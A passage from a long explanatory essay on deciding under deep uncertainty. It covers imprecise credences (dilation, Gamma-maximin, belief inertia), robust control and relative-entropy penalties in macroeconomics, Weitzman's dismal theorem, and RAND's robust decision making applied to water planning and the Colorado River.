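Opaque sweetening is mainly a problem for agents who cannot rank outcomes, and less of one for agents with imprecise credences. Suppose the gamble yields the act f or the act h instead of a career, and the sweetener is worth 0.5. The sweetened gamble then has an expected utility 0.5 higher under every distribution, so maximality and E-admissibility require choosing it.

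### Dilation and unwelcome information

Evidence normally makes an opinion more precise, but it can make a credal set less precise, as an example from the philosopher Roger White shows. Your credence in H again runs from 0.1 to 0.8, but a friend knows whether H is true. The friend takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes "H" on one and "not H" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The friend then tosses the coin in front of you.

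Before the toss, your credence in heads is 0.5. If the coin lands with "H" facing up, it landed heads exactly if H is true. Suppose H has probability x. "H" faces up with probability ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½, and the coin lands heads with "H" up with probability ½x, so your new credence in heads is x, which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If "not H" faces up, your new credence is 1 − x, which runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Your credence in heads becomes much less precise whichever side you see, an effect called *dilation*.

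White found it absurd that looking at a coin you know to be fair should make you so unsure how it landed. James Joyce has defended dilation, and the arithmetic seems to support him. On seeing "H", someone with a precise credence of 0.8 in H would also move from 0.5 to 0.8 in heads. The markings connect the coin to H, so if you are very unsure about H, you become just as unsure about the coin.

Dilation causes more trouble when the agent has to act. Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads and a sure 4. If you choose before looking, the ticket is worth 5 and you take it. If you look first, the ticket's lower expectation falls to 1 or 2, so under Gamma-maximin you take the sure 4. Foreseeing this, you would pay any amount less than 1 not to look. Elga notes in his errata that Gamma-maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information, a result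 he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld.

This is real exploitation, because you could have looked for free, kept the ticket whichever side came up, and had the same prize without the fee. Whoever controls the coin can therefore charge you for covering it. Someone with a precise credence would not pay, since they can always ignore what they see. E-admissibility and maximality do not require you to pay either, because both permit you to keep the ticket after looking.

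### Changing plans

The underlying problem is that under Gamma-maximin, the plan that looks best at the start can stop looking best later. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, gives another example. Under Gamma-maximin, you prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Someone then draws a ball and tells you that it is not yellow. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so you want to swap bets. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid, so you could have known from the start that you would not strictly prefer your original bet after either announcement.

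In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed avoiding this problem by using only *rectangular* credal sets. A credal set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the coming news with any member's updated probabilities after each possible piece of news. The agent can then calculate lower expectations one stage at a time, and a plan that is best at the start remains best.

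For the urn, the probability of yellow runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red if the ball is not yellow runs from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of the two, so the probability of red runs from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1. You must therefore reason as if the urn might hold anywhere from 10 to 90 red balls, although you know that it holds exactly 30. The lower expectation of the bet on black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of the bet on red or yellow stays at 1/3. You now prefer red or yellow from the start and never change your mind, but you lose the preference for black or yellow that Ellsberg's urn made famous.

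The same repair would widen your credence in heads for White's fair coin to between 0.15 and 0.85 before the toss. The set also depends on what you expect to learn and when. Rectangular sets are therefore best suited to problems where each stage has its own separate uncertainty. They fit badly when you know something that connects the stages, such as the number of red balls or the fairness of a coin.

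### Belief inertia

Very wide credal sets can also make learning impossible. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a coin of completely unknown bias. If the credal set contains every distribution that the evidence allows, your credence in heads runs from 0 to 1. After you watch 1,000 tosses, of which 500 land heads, your credence in heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1.

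Some distributions in the set respond too slowly to evidence. Suppose one of them treats the coin as if you had already seen 13,000 heads and 1,000 tails. Its probability of heads starts at about 0.93. After 1,000 real tosses with 500 heads, it is still (13,000 + 500) / (14,000 + 1,000) = 0.9. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the set contains a distribution that assigns that probability to heads after the tosses. More tosses would move this distribution further, but the set will always contain others that respond even more slowly.

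Joyce accepts this result because someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no idea how to learn from its tosses. He also mentions that one might avoid it by excluding distributions that start close to certainty or rule out a range of biases. Vallinder proves that this does not work. For instance, if your credence initially spans 0.2 to 0.8, it will still span that whole range after any number of tosses.

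Limiting how resistant the distributions can be to new evidence does prevent inertia. If none of them may count for more than ten imaginary tosses, then after the 1,000 real ones your credence runs only from about 0.495 to 0.505. But the evidence doesn't determine that the limit should be ten, which matters for people who adopted imprecise credences to avoid going beyond their evidence. Vallinder argues that, on their view, inertia would affect almost all beliefs, because an agent with no evidence would have to start with nearly every distribution. He does not think this refutes imprecise credences as such, since people can choose a narrower set of distributions, but that choice is largely subjective, much like choosing a single distribution.

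### A contest between gamblers

People rarely face a bookie who knows their credal set. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tests how imprecise agents do in more ordinary conditions by comparing simulated gamblers who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, a gambler sees four new tosses and then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains, at odds that vary at random. The chance of heads stays fixed throughout a test, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

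The best precise gambler, called Stan, starts by treating every bias as equally likely. Peden and colleagues report that, in the group's earlier experiments, Stan did better than the imprecise Bayesians they tested and at least as well as every other gambler. They also examine Alpha Cut, an updating rule that could remove the stubborn distributions by discarding those that fit the evidence too poorly. They find that it has its own problems with coherence, performance and representing ambiguity.

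These results count against the idea that imprecision is a safer way to learn from little data. But the contest favors Stan, because an even starting distribution makes little difference after a few dozen tosses of the same coin, and abstaining means missing many profitable bets. Governments deciding how high to build a sea wall do not get 1,000 similar tries, and they may not know which starting distribution to treat as even.

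### Which charges stick

| Charge | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing both of Elga's bets | Avoided if the agent can predict its choices | Permitted unless the agent judges the series as a whole |
| Accepting swaps from f to h to m | Avoided | Permitted unless the agent remembers what it gave up |
| Paying to avoid free information | Sometimes required | Never required |

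The most damaging charge is that Gamma-maximin can require an agent to accept a sure loss, whereas the other two rules only permit one. Rectangular credal sets avoid that loss, but only by discarding something the agent knows. Belief inertia comes from the choice of credal set, so it affects all three rules equally.

An agent that follows E-admissibility and sticks to one distribution throughout a series avoids all three charges in the table. Elga could say that such an agent might as well have had a precise credence from the start. The two sides would then differ little in practice, since he allows that people with the same evidence may have different precise credences. They would still disagree about whether an agent must have a precise credence before it faces any choice, and whether it may use a different one for a later, unrelated choice.

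## How do economists allow for wrong models and extreme risks?

The evidence may give little guidance on which probability distributions to include in a credal set. A central bank often has this problem. Its staff estimate a model of the economy from a few decades of data and know that it is wrong in some respects. They cannot list all the ways it might be wrong, so they cannot write down a credal set that covers them.

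The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed a method from engineers, who design control systems to keep working even if the equations behind them are slightly wrong. In *robust control*, the decision-maker keeps the working model as a baseline but imagines an opponent who changes its probabilities to do as much harm as possible. The opponent faces a penalty that grows as the changed probabilities move further from the baseline.

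### A price on pessimism

The price depends on *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the baseline gives state s the probability P(s) and the opponent changes it to Q(s), the relative entropy is

R(Q, P) = Σ Q(s) × log(Q(s) / P(s))

with natural logarithms. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. The decision-maker values an act f at

V(f) = min over Q of [EU_Q(f) + ξ × R(Q, P)]

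where the penalty ξ is the price of one unit of relative entropy. Economists call preferences of this kind *multiplier preferences*. As Hansen and Sargent show in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the opponent's best choice is

Q*(s) = P(s) × exp(−u(s)/ξ) / Σ P(t) × exp(−u(t)/ξ)

where u(s) is the utility of f in state s, and the sum runs over all states t. This *exponential tilting* multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that is larger for worse outcomes, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Putting Q* back into the objective gives

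V(f) = −ξ × log Σ P(s) × exp(−u(s)/ξ)

Take a gamble that yields utility 10 or 0 with equal chances, and let the penalty be 10. The factors are exp(−1) = 0.37 for the good outcome and exp(0) = 1 for the bad one, so the worst-case probability of 0 is 1 / 1.37 = 0.73. Expected utility under that distribution is 2.69. The opponent's payment adds 10 × 0.111 = 1.11, which brings the value of the gamble to 3.80. With other penalties, the results are:

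| Penalty ξ | Worst-case probability of 0 | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.80 |
| 1 | above 0.999 | 0.69 |

A very high penalty gives ordinary expected utility, and a penalty close to zero gives maximin. With a penalty of 10, the decision-maker would choose a guaranteed 4 over the gamble.

The decision-maker can also set a limit on relative entropy instead of penalizing it. The opponent may then choose any distribution within the limit, which amounts to Gamma-maximin with those distributions as the credal set. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) relate both versions to maxmin expected utility.

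Relative entropy is convenient to calculate with, but a deeper reason to use it is that, within a broad class of penalties, only relative entropy satisfies the sure-thing principle. This follows from a theorem by the economist Tomasz Strzalecki, which *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) draws on. The economist Christopher Sims rejected robust control in 2001 because it violates that principle. The theorem partly resolves his objection, which still applies to a fixed limit but not to multiplier preferences.

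However, preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle cannot produce the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. If the baseline gives red, black and yellow a probability of 1/3 each, a bet on red and a bet on black have the same value whatever the penalty. The usual choices arise only if the opponent can distort the unknown mix of black and yellow but not the draw itself. The decision-maker then follows a special case of the smooth model.

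Hansen and Sargent therefore use two penalties, one for changing the probabilities within a model and one for changing the weights on different models. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that the two combine into a single relative entropy only when they are equal. An agent with equal penalties considers only the overall probability of each outcome, and so is again indifferent between red and black. Hansen and Sargent find equal penalties too restrictive for many problems.

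### How large should the penalty be?

One way to set the penalty is to ask whether past data could already have ruled out the worst case. Suppose an analyst picks whichever model fits the data better, the baseline or the worst case. The *detection-error probability* is the analyst's chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the two models. If it is close to one half, the data can hardly distinguish the models, and worrying about the worst case is reasonable. If it is close to zero, the decision-maker is worrying about a model that the data have largely ruled out.

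For the gamble with a penalty of 10, the analyst has to distinguish a 50% chance of the bad outcome from a 73% chance. With ten past results, the analyst is wrong about 22% of the time. With fifty results, the error rate falls to about 4%, so someone with that much evidence should probably use a higher penalty.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture based on work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, applies this test to 235 quarters of American consumption data. The opponent there lowers average growth by w standard deviations of the quarterly shock, and the detection-error probability with T quarters of data is

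p = Φ(−|w| × √T / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If p is 10%, w is about 0.17, and yearly growth in the worst case is about 1.65% instead of 2%. Even with almost sixty years of data, then, it is reasonable to fear growth a third of a point lower than the estimate.

The lecture uses investors' fear of a wrong model to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Standard models can match the gap only if investors are far more averse to risk than they appear to be when they buy insurance or choose a portfolio. Fear of a wrong model has the same effect on prices as this extra risk aversion. But in the lecture's simpler model of consumption, the fear must be strong enough to lower the detection-error probability to about 3%, so the data come close to ruling out the model investors fear.

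The method replaces the obscure number ξ with a chance of error, which is easier to discuss. Someone still has to decide whether that chance should be 5%, 10% or 20%.

### Should an uncertain central bank do less?

The economist William Brainard argued in 1967 that policymakers who are unsure how strongly their policy works should use less of it. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose that inflation will be x points above target if the central bank does nothing. Raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation by k points on average, but the true effect has a variance of σ². A bank that minimises the expected square of the miss should raise the rate by

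r = kx / (k² + σ²)

Let x be 2, k be 1 and σ be 0.5. A bank that was sure of the effect would raise the rate by 2 points, but this bank should raise it by only 1.6. With a rise of 2 points, inflation is on target on average but has a variance of 0.25 × 2² = 1, so the expected squared miss is 1. With a rise of 1.6 points, inflation is 0.4 points above target on average, but its variance is only 0.64, so the expected squared miss is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Economists call this smaller response *attenuation*.

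Brainard assumes that the central bank knows the probability distribution of its policy's effect. When economists first applied robust control to monetary policy, around 2000, they tended to find the opposite of his result, that an uncertain bank should respond more strongly. Barlevy applies worst-case reasoning to Brainard's own problem and shows that it does not always lead to aggressive policy, contrary to what some had concluded from the early work.

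Suppose the bank knows only the range in which the effect lies. The largest miss always occurs at one end of the range, so the bank chooses the rise that makes the misses at the two ends equal. If the effect is certainly positive, that rise is x divided by the midpoint of the range. If it could be zero or negative, the bank should do nothing. With x = 2, this gives:

| Effect of a one-point rise | Robust rise in the rate |
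|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.86 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0 |

So the robust bank may do less than a fully informed one, the same, or more. It does less if the effect could be much stronger than expected, and more if it could be much weaker.

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. If the effect lies between 0.01 and 1.5, the bank raises the rate by 2.65 points and its largest possible miss is 1.97. If the lower end moves to −0.01, the bank does nothing and its largest possible miss is 2. This tiny change in the range switches the bank from a strong response to none, which reduces its largest possible miss by only a few hundredths of a point. If the true effect is 1, the bank then misses the target by 2 points instead of 0.65.

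The early models recommended stronger action because they dealt with other kinds of uncertainty. Sargent's 1999 model dealt with uncertainty about how long economic shocks last. In Barlevy's simplified version, a share ρ of each period's inflationary pressure carries over to the next, and the central bank must choose how much of the last period's pressure to offset. It would offset 70% if it knew that ρ was 0.7, but if it knows only that ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9, the robust choice is about 77%. Underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it, because persistent shocks build up and make the resulting misses larger. A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the range would also offset more than 70%, so the stronger response does not depend on worst-case reasoning.

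In a model by the economist Marc Giannoni, the central bank has targets for both inflation and output but does not know how much output it must give up to bring inflation down. In the worst case, it must give up a lot. In Barlevy's simplified version, the robust bank therefore works harder to keep output steady and lets inflation vary more, so whether it counts as aggressive depends on which target you consider.

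### Who chooses the worst case?

Sometimes the facts determine the worst case. Barlevy describes a hiker who is one mile from a long straight road but has forgotten which direction it is in. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point guarantees reaching the road within about 7.3 miles, and the best possible route guarantees it within about 6.4. The known distance determines which possibilities the hiker should consider, but a central bank has no such fact and must choose both the baseline and the penalty.

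The economist Lars Svensson objected that very unlikely models may then determine the policy. Barlevy replies that a bank that has not assigned probabilities to the models has no basis for calling one unlikely. That does not seem to follow, because people can have good reason to think a model far-fetched without having an exact probability for it. Sims suggested a more modest use for the method, in which a bank calculates the robust policy, works out which beliefs would justify it, and then considers whether those beliefs are plausible. Hansen and Sargent also think that worst-case probabilities are worth inspecting, although they do not treat them as anyone's actual beliefs.

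Central bankers have used both arguments. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, helped popularise Brainard's case for caution. In August 2022, when euro-area inflation was near a record, Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank argued that uncertainty about how long it would last called for forceful action, much as in Sargent's model. Neither example shows that a central bank sets rates by a formal robust rule. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England have also published alternative scenarios alongside their main forecasts, a less formal way to allow for a wrong model.

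### The dismal theorem

A decision-maker can also be extremely cautious with a single probability distribution and no imaginary opponent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that a remote catastrophe can outweigh everything else in an ordinary expected utility calculation, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

Let C be consumption two centuries from now, after climate damage, as a share of today's consumption. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common version, utility is −1/C, so marginal utility, the value of one extra unit, is 1/C². If consumption halves, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable. If C is written as exp(−L), where L measures the loss, marginal utility is exp(2L), which grows exponentially with L.

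Suppose L has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The probability of very large losses then falls even faster than marginal utility rises, so expected marginal utility is finite. But in practice people have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data, and must give some weight to the possibility that it is very large. Averaging over the possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a *fat tail*. For large losses, its density falls only in proportion to 1/L^m, where m is larger if people have more data or firmer prior knowledge.

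An exponential always overtakes a power in the end. The table shows this for m = 10, with the last three columns relative to the first row:

| Loss L | Consumption as a share of today's | Probability density | Marginal utility | Density × marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1/1,000 | 150 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1/1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 1/1,100,000,000 | 1.6 quadrillion | 1.5 million |

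The last column falls at first but then grows without limit, so the sum over all losses is infinite. Expected utility likewise diverges to minus infinity. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost anything to have slightly more in the future.

More data raise the loss at which the problem starts but do not remove it, because m stays finite. With m = 10, the last column begins to rise at L = 5, when people have lost more than 99% of their consumption. With m = 100, it begins to rise at L = 50, when consumption is less than a billionth of a trillionth of today's. The infinity therefore comes from consumption levels far below what people need to survive.

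Weitzman knew this, and put a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation. He based the floor's level on the *value of a statistical life*. Studies put this value at roughly 100 years' consumption, which means that someone would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. In his model, a value of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. But the survival of civilisation may be worth far more per person than an individual life, and a value of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1%.

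If marginal utility today is 1, it is 10,000 at the first floor and 1,000,000 at the second. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting the floor adds 0.01 to expected marginal utility in the first case and 1 in the second. The floor makes the expected value finite, but that value depends heavily on the floor's level, which nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman thought economists didn't need to assume ambiguity aversion separately for extreme risks, because expected utility already gives great weight to uncertainty about the spread of outcomes. But this is an unusual defence of precise probabilities, because the calculation then depends on the part of the distribution people know least about.

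### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that a fat tail alone is not enough. Let η measure how steeply marginal utility rises as consumption falls, so that it was 2 in the example above. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to C^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite only if

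k + 2 − η > 0

It is finite with η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with η = 3.5 and k = 1. The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is fat enough and risk aversion is strong enough in combination. Nordhaus also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not appear to have a fat enough tail. This is weak reassurance, since economic records contain no collapse on the scale that worried Weitzman.

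Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is more persuasive. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original function, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society would pay at those odds, and it is hard to see why one should.

He also noticed that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect what we do. To see whether extreme events matter for a decision, he suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer ones. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line to protect them from once-a-century earthquakes. If planning for once-in-a-thousand-year or once-in-ten-thousand-year earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the planners can stop there. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then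 1,000 metres, the analysis has no stable answer.

The economist Robert Pindyck likewise argued in 2011 that marginal utility should have an upper limit, which keeps expected marginal utility finite however fat the tail is. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely.

The economist Antony Millner thought that a more general version of the theorem could meet the objections about policy and fat tails, but not the one about utility. However, limiting how bad a catastrophe can be raises the ethical question of how society should value one, especially if it changes how many people ever live. Standard climate economics is poorly equipped to answer that question.

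Weitzman's best reply is that the problem remains after the infinity is removed, because any floor or cut-off gives a finite answer but a different floor may give a very different one. This weaker claim survives the criticisms. In the same 2011 symposium as Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Economists who leave extreme outcomes out of a cost-benefit analysis need to show that including them would not change its advice.

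### Climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Weitzman combined 22 studies from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5% and the chance of more than 10°C at about 1%. He then allowed for gases that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost. This gave about a 5% chance of more than 10°C and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

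In 2021, the IPCC narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to very likely between 2°C and 5°C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, whereas Weitzman had given the same chance to more than 7°C. Extreme warming from a doubling is therefore less likely than he assumed, which weakens his numerical case for drastic action.

The theorem does not depend on those numbers. Weitzman argued that even a firm upper limit on warming would not remove the problem, because nobody knows how much damage very high temperatures would do. A society might adapt to 6°C of warming at great expense or fail to adapt at all, and better estimates of climate sensitivity cannot show which.

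### Where the data run out

Robust control has a similar weakness with rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a disaster each quarter is 1 in 10,000 in the baseline model and 1 in 1,000 in the worst case. An analyst with 235 quarters of data would pick the wrong model about 41% of the time, because the data would probably contain no disaster under either model. A detection-error test that easily limits how pessimistic the decision-maker can be about average growth would therefore still allow them to treat disaster as ten times as likely as in the baseline.

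If utility has no lower limit, multiplier preferences can give a value of minus infinity even when expected utility is finite. Suppose again that utility is −1/C and that L is normal with a known standard deviation, so that expected utility is finite. The value under multiplier preferences is minus infinity, whatever the weight on the entropy penalty. When the opponent moves a little probability to a very large loss, the penalty grows roughly with the square of L, while the harm grows exponentially. Hansen and Sargent's formula for the worst-case distribution does not apply here because the sum in its denominator is infinite.

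Economists who use either method for catastrophic risks therefore have to decide how bad the worst outcome could be, and they cannot settle this by collecting more years of ordinary data. They can at least report how their advice changes with different limits on the worst outcome, as in Nordhaus's test for the building code.

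## How do planners test policies against many futures?

A central bank can start from a baseline model and ask how wrong it might be. People who plan reservoirs, flood defences or power grids often have a detailed simulation but cannot agree on which assumptions to feed into it, so they have no baseline. They can run the simulation under many sets of assumptions and look for a policy that does tolerably well under most of them. The best-known method of this kind is *robust decision making* (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

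### What an unreliable model is good for

RDM grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s, RAND was building computer simulations of combat to help the US military choose weapons and strategies. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set off on a voyage of about two months, and everyone knew what forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight could be worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

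In 1993, Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. A *consolidative* model combines everything known into one best estimate, and people use it to predict. An *exploratory* model shows what would follow from many different assumptions, none of which has special status. Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*, describe the second kind as a thinking aid. A model that cannot predict next decade's rainfall may still show that a water plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth, which is useful to know however likely that drop is.

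This only works if the model is right about how rainfall affects the plan. Analysts can vary the inputs and swap models, but they cannot explore a factor that all their models leave out. The Channel Tunnel forecasts left out low-cost airlines, so running them thousands of times would not have revealed that threat.

### A water plan, step by step

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND applied the method for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency drew up a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

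To frame the choice, the people involved first agree on their goals, their options, what they are unsure about, and a model that connects these. The agency was unsure about six things, including the future climate, the price of imported water and whether it could meet its recycling target. It counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

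The analysts then tested the plan in 200 futures running to 2030, each with a different combination of assumptions. It failed in about 120 of them.

The third step, *scenario discovery*, is to find a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails. Analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain. The result is a short list of conditions, such as "rainfall down by more than 10% and import prices up by more than 30%". A good list covers most of the failures and few of the successes. Adding conditions usually excludes more successes, but it also excludes some failures and makes the list harder to understand.

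In the Inland Empire, the plan became too expensive when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that seeped into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan would probably do reasonably well.

The last step is to revise the policy and test it again. RAND compared the original plan with six alternatives:

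| Plan | Futures in which it cost too much (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Original plan | about 120 |
| Original plan, with a review every five years and corrections if needed | about 30 |
| The same, with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years | 25 |
| Original plan with every proposed improvement made at once | almost none |

The agency chose the third option because making every improvement at once would have been much harder. Most of the benefit came from the regular reviews, which cost little at first.

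Scenario discovery can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress agreed to bear part of the losses from very large attacks if insurers resumed cover. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew this guarantee, and wanted to know if doing so would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 inputs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had found the guarantee costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay none of the uninsured losses. With almost any other share, they would have found that the guarantee saved money.

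### Measures of robustness

Analysts usually call a policy robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures. They can measure this by the share of futures in which the policy meets a target, by its regret, or by its worst result, as in maximin. Suppose a simulation gives three water projects these net benefits, in millions of dollars, in five futures:

| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share of futures with at least 6 | Largest regret | Worst result |
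|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| Wells | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| Reservoir | 12 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 2 | 2 |

The canal meets the target most often, the reservoir has the smallest maximum regret, and the wells have the best worst result. Which project looks best depends as much on the target as on the measure. With a target of 4, the wells succeed in every future and the other two projects succeed in 80%. With a target of 8, only the reservoir ever succeeds. Planners should therefore base the target on something other than the results, such as the water level below which a dam's turbines stop working.

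Counting futures has the same weakness as equal weighting. If the analysts had included five more futures like the fifth, the canal would have met the target in 40% of futures instead of 80%. Meeting the target in 80% of futures therefore does not mean an 80% chance of success.

Analysts can reduce this problem by working out how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) illustrates RDM with an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The study's model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the researchers selected 1,611 futures that all reproduced economic history since 1950 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by mid-century. A tax alone did best if climate damage was low and new technologies spread easily, and a tax combined with subsidies did best otherwise. The researchers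 then plotted which policy had the better expected result for each combination of two probabilities, the probability of severe damage and the probability of obstacles to new technology. Readers who disagreed about those probabilities could see whether their disagreement affected the choice. This resembles comparing acts across a credal set, except that the researchers did not have to decide which distributions belonged in the set.

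### The Colorado River

The largest recent application is on the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The rules for operating its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the dams, first used RDM there in a 2012 study with RAND, and has now used methods of this kind to compare replacements for the expiring rules.

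The Bureau of Reclamation had funded research on predicting the Colorado River's flow since 2004, but the predictions had improved little. Its earlier plans relied on estimated probabilities of shortage. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), those estimates did not convey the real risks, and this contributed to the weak protection against the drought that began in 2000.

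The final study tested six sets of rules against 400 possible futures for the river. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains the method behind the earlier draft, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures for each set of rules, running from 2027 to 2060. Robustness was the share of futures in which a set of rules met a goal. Specialists helped set goals for 17 concerns, such as fish, electricity and air quality. One goal was that Lake Powell should never fall below 3,500 feet above sea level, which is ten feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam can no longer produce power.

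To find out when each set of rules would fail, the analysts tried 15 statistics of the river's flow one at a time, such as the flow in the driest year or the driest decade. One set, called Supply Driven, ties releases from Lake Powell to the average natural flow over the previous three years. Under these rules, the lake is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over some ten-year period. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million.

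The threshold is approximate, because the analysts set it so that about 90% of the futures on the safe side really were safe. The gap between 11.8 and 11.9 therefore means little. Planners can still conclude, without estimating the probability of another such drought, that these rules would probably not protect the lake if the recent drought recurred.

No set of rules in the study was best for everything, because water kept in the reservoirs protects the dams but does not reach farms and cities. In the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stop the reservoirs from falling. The seven states that share the river failed to agree on long-term rules.

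In August 2026, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework instead, under which officials will set detailed rules for about two years at a time. The framework allows for cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada, which normally receive 7.5 million from Lake Mead. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, reported that the plan might lead to a legal battle. Planners can use simulations to estimate how large the cuts may have to be, but the states were also arguing about who should bear them.

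### Does the method improve decisions?

The evidence that RDM improves outcomes is thin. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in the Inland Empire occurred in RAND's model, and it does not show that the region's water has since been cheaper or more reliable. To find out whether RDM has such effects, researchers would have to compare agencies that used it with similar agencies that did not, over many years. Researchers have run a few laboratory experiments and field trials with people who use the tools, but the method's developers accept that it needs much more evaluation.

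There is better evidence that people use the results. By November 2025, 791 people had registered for an online tool for designing and testing their own rules for the Colorado River, and they had created 356 strategies. The tool helped shape two of the options the Bureau studied. Lempert and colleagues report that RDM helped the Inland Empire agency build support for its plan, even among people who doubted climate change. But the Colorado River states failed to agree after four years of consultation, which suggests that whether such methods build support depends on how much the parties stand to lose.

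The terrorism insurance study makes a stronger case because it found a reasoning error that anyone can check. Congress renewed the guarantee, but it might have done so without the study.

The method can also miss good policies. Planners who test only a short list drawn up in advance learn which of those policies is most robust, but they learn nothing about policies they left out. Moallemi and colleagues cite several studies in which testing a preset list overlooked important trade-offs, and they report that analysts increasingly use optimisation algorithms to search for better candidates. These searches need even more model runs, and many organisations already cannot afford to build a suitable model.

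### Info-gap theory

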